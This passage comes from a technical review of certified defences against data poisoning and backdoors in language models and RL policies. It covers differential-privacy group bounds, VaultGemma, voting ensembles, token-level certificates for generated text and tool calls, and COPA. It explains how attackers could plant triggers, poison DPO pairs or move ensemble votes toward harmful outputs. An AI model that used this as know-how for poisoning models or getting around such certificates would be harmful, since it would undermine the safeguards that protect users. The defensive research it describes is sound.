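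The fixed order also means that the proof covers replaced examples but not inserted ones. A replacement takes the old example's place in its batch, but an insertion may shift every later example and so change many batches. To cover insertions, the developer would need to assign each example to a batch by a rule that depends only on that example, much as a hash assigns examples to shards.

### What the GPT-2 case study trains

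*Abstract Gradient Training* includes a case study described as fine-tuning GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 40,000 film reviews. The experiment keeps GPT-2's weights fixed and uses the model to convert each review into 768 numbers, then trains a separate network with one layer of 100 neurons to label the review positive or negative. That network has about 77,000 weights, compared with 124 million in the smallest GPT-2. The batch size is larger than the dataset, so the three passes through the data produce only three updates.

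In the case study, the researchers used the bounds to reduce the noise needed to keep predictions private, and did not test poisoning. The same approach could suit a small classifier built on top of a fixed language model, such as a classifier that detects harmful responses. The certificate would cover the classifier's training data, but not the language model's training data or the text that model generates.

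### Differential privacy and the group bound

Researchers developed differential privacy to stop published results from revealing any one person's data. It also limits poisoning, because an item with little influence on training can do little harm. A randomised training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets A and B that differ in one item and any set S of possible results,

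P(M(A) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(B) is in S) + δ.

With ε = 2, changing one item can multiply the probability of any result by at most 7.4, plus a small allowance δ. The usual method is DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds random noise at every update. Clipping limits how much one example can change the weights, and the noise masks a change of that size.

Applying the definition k times gives a bound for k changed items, which *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) uses to certify predictions:

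P(bad | poisoned) ≤ e^(kε) × P(bad | clean) + δ(e^(kε) − 1) ÷ (e^ε − 1).

Here "bad" can be any failure the developer wants to rule out. Suppose that clean training would produce it with probability one in a million, that ε is 2, and that δ is small enough to ignore.

| Changed items | Highest probability of the failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.0000074 |
| 3 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 0.022 |
| 6 | 0.16 |
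| 7 | No guarantee, because the bound exceeds 1 |

The bound grows exponentially with the number of changes, so a larger budget requires a much smaller ε. To keep the probability below 1% after 250 changes, ε would have to be about 0.037, even ignoring the δ term. That would require far more noise, or far more data to offset the noise.

The developer also has to justify the figure of one in a million. Measuring it would take about 3 million clean training runs without a failure, so the developer has to support it with an argument. The argument is easy for some attacks. For example, a clean model is very unlikely to output one particular attacker's web address. The argument is harder for failures that clean models sometimes produce, such as biased advice. If clean training gives a bad answer 1% of the time, two changes raise the bound to 55%.

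#### What the attacker must not know

Guarantees based on voting or weight bounds still hold if the attacker knows the random seed, but those based on differential privacy do not. The definition of differential privacy compares two datasets chosen independently of the noise, and an attacker who knew the noise could choose poisoned data to exploit it. The threat model must therefore include the assumption that the noise stays secret until the attacker can no longer change the data.

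The probability also describes the training process rather than the finished model. A bound of 2.2% means that at most 2.2% of possible training runs would end in the failure. The developer releases the model from one run and cannot tell from the bound whether that run ended in the failure.

In return, the developer does not need to know the trigger. If the attacker chooses a trigger and a target command before training, the bound applies to that pair, provided clean training would almost never connect the two. The developer therefore has a guarantee before deployment, which is hard to get by certifying one input at a time. The guarantee is weaker against an attacker who can search the finished model for a trigger that happens to work, because the probability that at least one exists may be high even after clean training.

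### A privately pretrained language model

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google pretrained entirely with DP-SGD, using the same 13-trillion-token dataset as the earlier model Gemma 2. The published guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The developers wanted to protect privacy and tested the model for memorised text, not for poisoning, but the same ε and δ can be used in the group bound.

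They give the results in the table above, because a δ this small adds almost nothing to the group bound for up to seven changes. At 13 changes, however, the δ term alone exceeds 1, so the bound gives no protection even against a failure that clean training would never cause.

This guarantee is even weaker against poisoned documents because the unit of change is a 1,024-token sequence, counted after the developers have sampled documents and packed them into sequences. Repeated sequences count separately, and the developers sampled some documents up to seven times. A single poisoned document could therefore account for seven changes, which is enough to leave no guarantee in the one-in-a-million example.

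Packing can make this worse. If the software joins documents end to end and cuts the text every 1,024 tokens, inserting one document shifts every later cut and changes many sequences. The guarantee does not cover those changes, because it starts from sequences that are already packed. A certificate for documents would need a packing rule that keeps the effect of each insertion local, and would have to treat all copies of a document as one unit. The threat model must also list the data behind the tokenizer, which the developers reused from earlier models and describe as non-private.

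Privacy also made the model less capable. VaultGemma answered 11.24% of TriviaQA's factual questions correctly, while Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, answered 39.75%. Part of that gap comes from Gemma 3's newer design and training recipe. Sinha and colleagues judge VaultGemma comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. Reducing ε from 2 to 0.037 with the same data and computing power would widen the gap.

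Differential privacy nevertheless has an important advantage for pretraining, because its guarantee carries over to later training. The set S in the definition can include every base model that would run the attacker's command after a particular course of clean fine-tuning. The bound then covers the finished agent, so the developer need not assume that fine-tuning removes backdoors. Pretraining the base model privately at least lets the developer bound the effect of a few changed sequences, whereas an ordinary ensemble that shares one base model has a certified radius of zero for pretraining data.

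### Certifying single predictions with private training

*Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) contrasts differential privacy, which protects an overall measure such as accuracy, with partition and vote, which protects each prediction. This contrast is fair for a single private model. To certify a single prediction with differential privacy, the developer has to train many models with different noise and output their most common answer.

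Suppose 99% of private training runs on the data in hand would label a picture "cat". With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, one change can raise the combined share of all other labels from 1% to at most 7.4%, so "cat" still wins. Two changes can raise it to as much as 55%, which could let another label win, so the certified radius is 1. With ε = 0.1, the radius would be 39. The bound holds in both directions, so it also applies if the data in hand are already poisoned.

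The group bound uses only the published ε and δ, but a developer who knows the clipping, noise and sampling settings can calculate the effect of k changes directly. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) does this with a privacy profile, a curve that gives the smallest valid δ for each ε. It treats each mix of insertions and removals separately, so a budget of k requires k + 1 calculations. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, its certificates were stronger than those from earlier analyses of private training.

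That work also found an error in one earlier analysis, which did not account for how changing more examples can push an update further. Anyone checking a privacy-based certificate should therefore look at how the calculation extends from one changed example to k.

The same framework covers triggers in images. The developer adds noise to the test picture as well as to training, and one calculation combines both sources of noise. This protects against triggers that alter the picture by a limited total amount, a limit with no good equivalent in text. The framework also works with partition and vote in place of DP-SGD. If the developer picks one of N shard models at random and b is the δ for the noise on the picture, the combined δ is

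k/N + (1 − k/N) × b.

With 100 shards and five changes, for example, the bound is 0.05 + 0.95b. The first term covers the chance of picking a poisoned model, and the second covers the chance of picking a clean model on which the trigger still succeeds.

The main computational burden is training enough private models to estimate how often they predict each label. Partition and vote also requires many models, but it trains each one without noise on a small part of the dataset, whereas each private model can learn from the whole dataset with added noise.

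### Why voting works with any training method

Partition and vote requires no information about training except which models an item could have reached. A developer can therefore use any optimiser, network or loss function, train for as long as necessary, and still rely on the same vote margin. The proof is no harder for large models than for small ones.

This freedom makes voting well suited to fine-tuning and preference training from a trusted base model, but voting requires splitting the data and running every model for each output.

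Weight bounds could reduce the number of shards, and *Abstract Gradient Training* suggests combining the two methods. If the bounds showed that a shard's model keeps its answer after any two replacements, the attacker would need at least three to change that shard's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' exact calculation for flipped labels uses the same principle. But the bounds must be tight enough to show that the answer survives even one replacement, and they are loosest for small datasets such as shards.

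### Methods for text classifiers

Several other certificates apply to text but only for classification. Ghitu and Wicker describe three of them:

- **TextGuard** (Pei and colleagues, 2023) uses shards and a majority vote to protect text classifiers against trigger words.
- **FCert** (Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers few-shot classification, where a system labels an input by comparing it with a handful of labelled examples. It measures distances between numerical representations of the texts in a way that limits the effect of a few poisoned examples.
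- **Randomised smoothing for text** (He and colleagues, 2025) certifies against backdoors by classifying many randomly altered versions of the text.

A defence against trigger words can use the word as its unit of change. The developer can shard words instead of examples, so that each model receives only the words that a hash assigns to it. A one-word trigger then reaches only one model, even if the attacker puts it in thousands of examples. Any false labels on those examples still reach every model, so the proof has to deal with them separately.

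All three methods need a short list of labels. A spam filter can give a hundred altered copies of an email the same label, but a hundred generated replies would split the vote, as they do with partitioning. Few-shot classification also needs labelled examples to measure distances from, and an open-ended response has no fixed set of labels to compare.

Ghitu and Wicker also describe work by Xiang and colleagues (2024) that does give guarantees for generated text, but against an attacker who corrupts documents that the model looks up while answering. The system answers from each document separately and combines the results. The proof does not cover the training data, so it offers no protection against a poisoned model.

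### Combining methods across stages

Different training stages can use different proofs, provided the developer combines them correctly. Suppose a base model is pretrained privately, and an ensemble of 20 models starts from it, each fine-tuned on its own shard. For a given input, call a base "unsafe" if some set of at most k₂ changes to the fine-tuning data would make the ensemble produce a harmful output. Let p be the probability that clean private pretraining produces an unsafe base. If the attacker also makes k₁ changes to the pretraining data, the probability of an unsafe base is at most

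e^(k₁ε) × p + δ(e^(k₁ε) − 1) ÷ (e^ε − 1).

This is a joint certificate for both stages, because the definition of an unsafe base already includes every attack on the fine-tuning data. The certificate requires that the fine-tuning data do not depend on the pretraining data. Its weak point is p, which the developer would have to estimate by pretraining many bases or justify by argument. A successful vote on one base shows that this base is safe but does not show that unsafe bases are rare.

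The next table matches each method to the threat models it suits.

| Method | Unit of change | Failure it can rule out | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds on weights | Replaced, removed or slightly altered example | A changed label, or a rise in average error | Small classifiers, or the last layers of a trusted model |
| Mixed-integer program | Replaced or altered example, including flipped labels | Any number of test errors above the exact worst case | Linear models with a few hundred examples |
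| Differential privacy | The unit used in private training, such as a sequence or a user | A failure that clean training would almost never cause | Pretraining, for a budget of a few units |
| Partition and vote | Anything a hash can assign to a shard, such as a document, domain or annotator | Any change to an output, or a stated harmful output | Fine-tuning and preference training from a trusted base |
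| TextGuard, FCert and text smoothing | Trigger word or labelled example, depending on the method | A changed label | Text classification |

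## Computing a certificate for generated text

A voting ensemble generates text one token at a time. Each model reads the prompt and proposes the next token, the ensemble appends the token with the most votes, and every model continues from that shared text. The vote margin gives each token a radius, as it does for an image label. Deriving a guarantee for the whole answer from these radii is less straightforward.

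### The prefix problem

A certificate for one token assumes that the tokens before it, its prefix, are unchanged. Suppose an ensemble answers a question about cleaning worktops with "Use bleach and water", where each word is one token and the radii are 6, 2, 8 and 7. An attacker with four changes can change the second word to "vinegar", because its radius is only 2. The models then vote on what follows "Use vinegar". The radii of 8 and 7 came from votes cast after "Use bleach", so they no longer apply, even though both exceed four.

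The radius for the sentence is 2, the smallest of the four radii. An attacker with two changes can't alter "Use", so the models vote on the second word after the same prefix as before. The attacker can't alter that word either, and the same reasoning applies to each later word. With three changes, the second word may change, which changes the sentence regardless of the later words. The minimum is therefore the right radius for stability, the guarantee that no word changes.

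The attacker doesn't have to divide the budget among the tokens, because one poisoned model can cast a poisoned vote on every token. The share of tokens with a large enough radius is a misleading measure. If 99 out of 100 tokens have a large enough radius but the third does not, the certificate covers only the first two. Ghitu and Wicker therefore report the stability horizon, which is the number of tokens in the answer before the first one that the attacker could change.

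### Votes needed for one harmful token

Ghitu and Wicker's method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates how many changes a specific token, the target, would need to win. Suppose 20 models vote on the next word of a cleaning tip, with 11 for "water", 6 for "vinegar" and 3 for "soap". The developer wants to rule out "ammonia", which has no votes.

Three changes can alter the output, since moving three votes from water to vinegar puts vinegar ahead by 9 to 8. Electing ammonia takes more:

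1. The attacker moves votes from the leader to the target until the leader is level with second place. After five changes, water and vinegar have 6 votes each, soap has 3 and ammonia has 5.
2. Ammonia is still behind, so the attacker now takes votes from both leaders. One from each makes it 5, 5 and 3, with 7 for ammonia.
3. If the target were still behind when the leaders drew level with third place, the attacker would take votes from all three, and so on down the list.

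Ammonia needs seven changes to win outright. Six changes can only produce a tie at 6 votes each, so the validity radius is 6 if ties go against ammonia and 5 if they go in its favour. The stability radius for the same vote is 2.

There is a quick way to check such a result. If the target starts with t votes and gains x, it wins outright only if every rival ends with at most t + x − 1. The attacker can take away only x votes, so x changes are enough exactly when

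(total of the rivals' votes above t + x − 1) ≤ x.

For x = 6, water is over the limit by 6 votes and vinegar by 1. The total of 7 is more than 6, so the attack fails. For x = 7, only water is over the limit, by 5, so the attack succeeds.

The expression in Ghitu and Wicker's proof gives the same radius of 6, but it counts the votes the target ends with rather than the votes that must be changed. These counts are equal only if the target starts with no votes. If ammonia had soap's 3 votes, the expression would give a radius of 7, although 5 changes would be enough. Subtracting the 3 starting votes gives the correct radius of 4.

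A validity certificate helps most when the models split their votes among harmless options. If ten models begin a refusal with "I" and ten with "Sorry", changing one vote can alter the first token, but making "Sure" win requires changing eight. When the models are unanimous, the two kinds of certificate give almost the same radius.

### A harmful phrase needs every token

To certify against a harmful phrase, the developer gives the models the prompt and the beginning of the phrase, then computes the validity radius of the phrase's next token. The table shows invented votes for "Mix bleach with ammonia".

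| Next token of the phrase | Votes of the 20 models | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mix | Use 20 | 11 |
| bleach | water 11, bleach 9 | 2 |
| with | with 20 | 0 |
| ammonia | water 18, vinegar 2 | 10 |

Ghitu and Wicker take the minimum here, as they do for stability. This phrase would then have no certificate, because nearly any model would write "with" after "Mix bleach".

The smallest token radius is a sound bound but far too cautious, because the attacker needs all four tokens. To produce the phrase, the attacker must make "Mix" win straight after the prompt, which takes 11 changes, so an attacker limited to ten cannot produce it, however easy the later words are. If a phrase does harm only when complete, the developer can use the largest token radius instead. Even that may understate the number of changes needed, since the attacker has to win every token with the same set of poisoned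 models.

The minimum would be correct only if producing any one of these tokens, given the tokens before it, already counted as a failure.

### Voting on whole phrases

The models can also vote on several tokens at once. Each model writes a phrase of m tokens by itself, and the ensemble outputs the most common phrase. The proof is the same as for single tokens, with each possible phrase treated as a label. The prefix problem does not arise within a phrase, because each model's phrase depends only on the prompt and that model's own training data.

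Voting on phrases can give a larger radius than voting on single tokens. Suppose 12 models begin with "Clean" and 8 with "Wipe". A vote on the first token has a margin of 4 and a radius of 1. If the 12 go on to write identical phrases while the other 8 each write something different, the leading phrase gets 12 votes and every other phrase gets 1, so the radius is 5.

However, fewer models vote for the same phrase when phrases are longer. If each model has a 90% chance of choosing the common wording at each token, about 12 of 20 models will still agree after 5 tokens, but only two or three after 20. Ghitu and Wicker recommend phrases of 5 to 20 tokens.

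They tested five-token phrases on two models trained on preference data. The first ten tokens were about as stable as under token-by-token voting, and later phrases were considerably more stable. They read the answers and found that the models tended to settle into a standard refusal. A stable refusal is useful on a harmful request, but the result is little evidence of how stable a long, informative answer would be.

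Votes scatter less when the developer has the models vote on something simpler than the full text. The proof holds for any fixed rule that turns each model's output into a label, such as extracting the name of the tool it calls. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) defends against corrupted retrieved documents by extracting keywords from each separate answer, keeping the frequent ones and having a language model write the final answer from them. To defend against poisoned training data, this method would need a final language model whose own training data the attacker can't reach.

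Narang and colleagues match different wordings by comparing numerical representations of short continuations. They trained two models to end answers with a joke, one introducing it with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:". Requiring agreement on exact tokens kept the joke in 5 of 128 answers, while matching by meaning kept it in 111. They offer no certificate for matching by meaning.

#### Using probabilities instead of votes

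Models that would rarely write the same answer may still give each other's answers similar probabilities. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, base a guarantee on this. Their algorithm picks a model at random, has it write a complete answer and asks every model for the probability of that answer. It accepts the answer with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities) ÷ (average of all the probabilities).

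If the algorithm rejects R answers in a row, it gives no answer. For any set of harmful answers, even one that nobody has written down, the chance that the algorithm gives an answer in the set is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

With 20 shards and five changes, at least 15 models are clean. If each clean model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer and R is 10, the ensemble's chance is at most one in 100,000. As with differential privacy, the developer has to justify the one-in-a-million figure.

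However, the algorithm often gives no answer because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, even harmless language models may overlap very little in their outputs. When Narang and colleagues tried it on two models that each began nearly every answer with its own planted word, it returned no answers. Their own method, which combines the models' predictions token by token, could drop the planted word and still answer.

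### One budget for many answers

If a user replies "Are you sure?" to dangerous advice, an attacker who wants the user to follow it has to control both answers. The same poisoned models must change the outcome of both votes, and models that can change one may not be able to change the other.

Suppose seven models vote on two prompts, with ties going to the current winner. On the first prompt, models 1, 2 and 3 vote for the winner, 4 and 5 for the runner-up, and 6 and 7 for a third option. On the second, models 5, 6 and 7 vote for the winner, 1 and 2 for the runner-up, and 3 and 4 for a third option. Changing one model can overturn either result, so neither prompt has a certificate for k = 1. But overturning the first result requires changing model 1, 2 or 3, and overturning the second requires changing model 5, 6 or 7. No single change can overturn both, so a collective certificate guarantees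 that at least one result stands, though it doesn't specify which.

Chen, Li et al. (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, developed collective certificates for classifiers. A solver searches for the set of poisoned models that changes the most predictions at once, and the certificate is the number of test cases minus that maximum. The gains were small in their experiments with 20 models. On one dataset with 10,000 test cases, the number certified rose from 9,599 to 9,718 against one change and from 4,686 to 4,930 against five.

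#### Errors in the printed program

Ghitu and Wicker adapt this program to generated text, but the version they print does not give a valid certificate. For each prompt and model, it includes a number R, the budget the attacker must use on that model to gain a vote for the target. A value of K + 1, one more than the whole budget, means that the model is useless to the attacker. According to their proof, this value belongs to models that already vote for the target, but the printed definition reverses the two cases and assigns it to every model that does not. If the target has no votes, the program then finds that no attack can succeed, whatever the budget. In the example of 11, 6 and 3 votes, it would certify that seven changes cannot elect ammonia, although they can.

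The theorem that accompanies the program is reversed too. The program maximises A(K), the share of prompts on which the attack succeeds, but according to the theorem at least that share keep their original predictions. The guaranteed share should be 1 − A(K), as in Chen and colleagues' version. The reported percentages fall as the budget grows, so the experiments probably used 1 − A(K), but we can't tell from the percentages whether the code also has the reversed cases.

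Even with both errors corrected, the program would still miss some successful attacks. Suppose two tokens have six votes each and eight others have one each. An attacker who moves seven of the single votes to the target wins by 7 to 6. The program counts two for a vote taken from a leader but only one for a vote taken from a minor token, so this attack scores 7. Success requires 7.33, so the program classifies the prompt as safe. The attacker could have won this prompt with fewer changes by moving five of the leaders' votes, but the seven models that cast the single votes may be the ones that work on many other prompts.

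The program for stability has the same reversed cases. It also includes only the runner-up as a possible new winner, whereas Chen and colleagues consider every rival.

In a conversation, unlike in a set of independent test cases, the second prompt contains the first answer, so changing that answer changes the input to the second vote. To certify against two harmful answers in a row, the developer would have to compute the second vote with the first harmful answer already in the conversation, as with the tokens of a harmful phrase. Ghitu and Wicker's experiments use batches of 100 prompts instead of conversations.

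### Certified tool calls

In the tool-use experiment, Ghitu and Wicker used low-rank adaptation to fine-tune 500 copies of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct on 100 examples each. They then certified the ensemble's calls against a switch to any other valid tool.

The median radius was 249, or 0.5% of the 50,000 training examples. For at least half the test cases, no combination of up to 249 insertions and removals could have switched the call to another tool. If the hash covers the whole example, rewriting one counts as two changes, so the guarantee covers only 124 rewritten examples. These results assume that the base model shared by the 500 copies is clean.

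The theoretical maximum for 500 shards is 250, so the models must have been almost unanimous in at least half the test cases. If the leading tool has v votes and the target has none, the target needs more than v/2 changes to win, so for 249 changes to fail, at least 498 of the 500 models must have chosen the leading tool. The number of shards therefore limited the median radius more than disagreement did, and using more, smaller shards might have certified more changes.

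This agreement could have several causes. With only 150 tools to choose from, the models' votes can't spread very widely. Models trained on random samples of 100 examples from one dataset also probably learn much the same thing. Finally, the models started out identical, so if they learned nothing from their shards and always chose their most probable token, they would agree at every prompt. The resulting certificates would be valid, but they would be nearly as large as possible only because the training data had no effect. A large radius therefore needs to be accompanied by evidence that the models learned from their shards.

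The tool-use models did learn, since the ensemble chose the right tool in 67% of tests, compared with 40% for the original model. In a second version, Ghitu and Wicker trained only the last three layers, and the median radius fell to 163, or a lead of about 326 votes. Training more of the network produced more agreement, so the shared starting point can't fully explain the agreement.

### Certified answers after preference training

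The other experiments cover DPO on the HH-RLHF preference pairs. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20-member ensembles of OLMo-1B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B, with each member trained for 250 steps on its own shard. The next table gives the share of prompts whose first token no attacker within the budget could change, with the average stability horizon in tokens in brackets.

| Model and voting rule | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 9 |
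|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, plain vote | 94.6% (6.14) | 83.2% (2.82) | 70.2% (1.44) | 58.5% (0.74) | 45.5% (0.50) |
| OLMo-1B, run-off | 100% (8.09) | 99.6% (6.55) | 96.3% (3.65) | 85.5% (1.89) | 62.0% (0.80) |
| Gemma2-2B, plain vote | 86.3% (5.75) | 66.2% (2.55) | 45.2% (1.26) | 26.8% (0.59) | 9.6% (0.25) |
| Gemma2-2B, run-off | 100% (8.31) | 98.9% (5.92) | 90.6% (3.18) | 72.5% (1.74) | 42.4% (0.78) |
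| Qwen1.5-4B, plain vote | 91.8% (6.30) | 79.7% (3.46) | 67.4% (2.08) | 50.2% (1.22) | 22.5% (0.45) |
| Qwen1.5-4B, run-off | 100% (7.96) | 99.2% (7.67) | 94.8% (4.52) | 80.1% (2.68) | 53.9% (1.30) |

The first token matters because it often determines whether the model refuses ("Sorry") or complies ("Sure"). Even against a single change, the certified part of an answer averages only six to eight tokens, or about half a sentence.

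The run-off, in which every model chooses between the two leading tokens, helps far more in text generation than it did on images. When Rezaei and colleagues added a run-off to Finite Aggregation, their certified fractions on image datasets rose by at most about 5 percentage points. For Gemma2-2B at k = 5, the gain over a plain vote is 45 points. Votes for the next token can scatter over many near-synonyms, and the run-off also counts the preferences of models that first voted for a token outside the top two.

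The collective program changed first-token stability by −0.4 to +9.2 percentage points relative to a plain vote. Gains of that size are plausible, but the program as printed doesn't prove them.

#### Sampling temperature

The models in these experiments drew each token at random. The temperature T controls how random the draw is. A model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives "I" a probability of 60% and "Sorry" 40%, a temperature of 0.25 makes them 84% and 16%, and a temperature of 0.15 makes them 94% and 6%. Twenty identical models would then cast about 17 votes for "I" at a temperature of 0.25 and about 19 at 0.15. Random sampling can therefore shrink the vote margin even when the models are identical.

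Ghitu and Wicker used a temperature of 0.25 for stability and 0.15 for validity, so some of the apparent advantage of validity may come from the lower temperature.

Levine and Feizi require each model's output to be a fixed function of its shard and the input, and Chen and colleagues note that a certificate is meaningful only for reproducible predictions. When sampling tokens randomly, a developer can meet this condition by giving each model its own fixed random seed for each token. If the models instead took random numbers in turn from one shared stream, a poisoned model that used extra numbers could alter the other models' votes. With fixed seeds, the certificate covers only that set of draws, and regenerating the answer with new seeds requires a new vote count.

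#### Validity results

For validity, the harmful text for each prompt was the dataset's unsafe response. The table below gives the share of prompts on which no attacker within the budget could make that response's first token win, with the average validity horizon in brackets. The collective rows give Ghitu and Wicker's reported figures.

| Model and certificate | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 9 |
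|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, individual | 100% (20.78) | 100% (19.67) | 99.1% (19.34) | 82.6% (14.69) | 54.8% (9.21) |
| OLMo-1B, collective | 100% (26.13) | 100% (25.61) | 100% (24.96) | 100% (24.23) | 99.0% (22.85) |
| Gemma2-2B, individual | 100% (20.49) | 100% (19.09) | 98.5% (18.45) | 65.6% (13.12) | 26.2% (8.19) |
| Gemma2-2B, collective | 100% (25.56) | 100% (24.93) | 100% (24.25) | 99.8% (23.23) | 95.5% (21.52) |
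| Qwen1.5-4B, individual | 100% (25.43) | 99.0% (23.87) | 95.6% (21.84) | 72.6% (14.72) | 38.6% (8.56) |
| Qwen1.5-4B, collective | 100% (26.64) | 100% (25.85) | 100% (24.91) | 99.2% (23.57) | 92.6% (21.16) |

The individual first-token figures are the most useful, because a model can't produce a response without producing its first token. On 99.1% of prompts, no set of five changes could have made the OLMo-1B ensemble produce the recorded unsafe response.

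The 100% figures at k = 1 need checking, however. They can be correct only if the ensemble's first token never matched the first token of the unsafe response, since a match would need no attack. That would be surprising if many of the answers, safe and unsafe, begin with "I". If the code used the printed radius expression without subtracting the target's existing votes, it would wrongly certify prompts where the two tokens match.

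The horizons are harder to interpret because Ghitu and Wicker's description doesn't match their formula. They describe the validity horizon as the length before an attacker can induce the harmful sequence, which suggests an unbroken run of tokens that the attacker can't produce. Their formula takes the last position at which the attacker fails, even if the attacker succeeds at earlier ones. An unbroken run of 20 would be surprising, because ordinary sentences contain many words that a model predicts without any poisoning, such as the "with" in "Mix bleach with". The published horizons therefore look more like last positions. If so, a horizon of 19 doesn't mean that the attacker would fail at each of the first 19 tokens.

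The collective figures can't be right if they describe the same votes as the individual ones. An attacker with nine changes controls nine of the 20 models and can make all nine vote for the target on every prompt. The attack fails on a prompt only if at least nine of the other eleven models agree on some other token. For OLMo-1B, seven changes were enough to make the unsafe first token win the vote on 17.4% of prompts, so the votes on those prompts must have been fairly divided. Checking every possible division of 20 votes shows that an attacker controlling nine models picked at random would succeed on such a prompt at least 78% of the time. A random pick would therefore succeed on at least 13.6% of all prompts on average, and the attacker's best pick must do at least as well.

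The true collective figure for OLMo-1B at k = 9 is therefore at most about 86%, compared with the reported 99.0%. The same calculation gives at most 73% for Gemma2-2B (reported as 95.5%) and 79% for Qwen1.5-4B (reported as 92.6%). Until someone corrects the program and reruns it, only the individual certificates should count as guarantees.

Even a correct collective certificate would limit only how many of the 100 prompts an attacker can corrupt at once. An attacker who targets a single prompt can use the whole budget on it, and the individual certificate then applies.

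### Is supervised fine-tuning more secure than DPO?

However the developer trains the models, 20 shards can certify at most 10 changes, while 500 shards can certify up to 250. The supervised fine-tuning results used 500 shards and the DPO results used 20, so the gap between a median radius of 249 and certificates that weaken by k = 9 doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning is more secure than DPO.

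The results are closer as a share of the maximum possible radius. In the DPO experiment, the OLMo-1B ensemble kept first-token validity at k = 9 on 54.8% of prompts, so its median radius was at least 9 out of a possible 10. The medians for Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B were 7 or 8. The tool-use ensemble is still ahead, but it chose from 150 tools, while the others answered open-ended questions. The two experiments also used different datasets, versions of OLMo and settings for low-rank adaptation.

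The proof assumes that the attacker fully controls every poisoned model, and it doesn't depend on how the models were trained. A larger radius therefore shows only that the models agreed more.

Attack experiments don't give a consistent ranking either. Sanderson and colleagues needed similar percentages of poison for each method. Their attack on fine-tuning worked with 2% of the refusal examples poisoned, and DPO poisoning alone reached a 100% success rate on their 1.7-billion-parameter model with 2% of the preference pairs swapped. Clean DPO deactivated the backdoor from fine-tuning but did not eliminate it, so a method's apparent security also depends on which stage comes last.

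DPO looked harder to poison in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026). With 10% of the preference pairs poisoned, two models learned to prefer the attacker's response in 98.7% and 99.6% of those pairs, up from 6.5% and 1.3%, but they produced such responses on new prompts only to a limited extent. This may be because DPO teaches a model to rank one response above another without necessarily making the preferred one likely.

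A fair comparison would use the same prompts, base model, number of shards and temperature. One ensemble would learn from the preferred responses by supervised fine-tuning, and the other from the full pairs by DPO. The developer would also have to check that both had learned equally well, because the ensemble that learned less could get a stronger certificate just by staying closer to the shared base model.

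## Certifying a policy learned from logged data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed log of past episodes, so a threat model can again specify one dataset and a number of changes to it. However, the trained policy is harder to certify than a classifier. If poisoning makes a warehouse robot turn left once where it would have gone straight, the robot enters an aisle that the clean policy never visits, and votes counted along the usual route don't show what it will do there. A language model has the same problem when its prefix changes, except that it generates its next input itself instead of receiving it from the environment.

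Poisoning can make the robot lose some reward on every delivery, or take one disastrous action, such as driving on when someone steps in front of it. The first harm requires a certificate on total reward, and the second requires one on single actions.

### What counts as one change to a log

*Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of poisoning. Trajectory-level poisoning happens during data collection, when one false action changes every later state in the episode, so the budget is a number of whole trajectories. In transition-level poisoning, the attacker edits individual steps in a finished log without affecting the steps around them, so the budget is a number of transitions.

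Take a log of 1,000 deliveries with 1,000 steps each.

| What the attacker does | Trajectories changed | Transitions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Misdirects the robot once, at step 200, during recording | 1 | up to 801 |
| Edits the reward at ten steps of one finished delivery | 1 | 10 |
| Edits the reward at one step in each of ten deliveries | 10 | 10 |
| Adds ten false deliveries | 10 | 10,000 |

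A certificate for ten trajectories covers all four attacks, while a certificate for ten transitions covers only the middle two. In general, a certificate for k altered trajectories also covers k altered transitions, because k transitions belong to at most k trajectories. The reverse does not hold, since a certificate for 999 transitions does not cover even one complete delivery in this log.

The size of an attack's budget also depends on how changes are counted. Liu and colleagues count an altered trajectory as one change. The earlier framework they compare with theirs counts it as two, as Levine and Feizi do. Under that convention, the attack in the third row uses a budget of 20.

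### Voting on actions

That earlier framework, *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), was the first to certify offline reinforcement learning against general poisoning. It adapts partition and vote to policies. A hash assigns each trajectory to a shard. For video games, the hash is based on the pixel values of all the trajectory's frames. The developer trains a separate policy, called a subpolicy, on each shard, and the subpolicies vote on every action.

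In the simplest version, the subpolicies vote on an action using only the current state, and the radius is calculated the same way as for an image label. This works well when the subpolicies agree, but Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only a few states where they disagree. They call these bottleneck states. In the game Breakout, for example, one wrong move as the ball reaches the paddle loses the ball.

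The paper's second version adds up the votes from the last W states, on the assumption that a good action usually stays good for several steps. In the paper's example, six subpolicies choose between two actions, here called "forward" and "wait", and ties go to forward.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for forward | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Votes for wait | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

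At state 7 the vote is tied, so changing one subpolicy can change the action, and the radius is zero. Over all seven states, forward leads 36 votes to 6, a lead of 30. A poisoned subpolicy can now change its vote at every state in the window, so one that always chose forward can reduce that lead by 14. Two can reduce it by only 28, but three can reduce it by 42, so the radius is 2.

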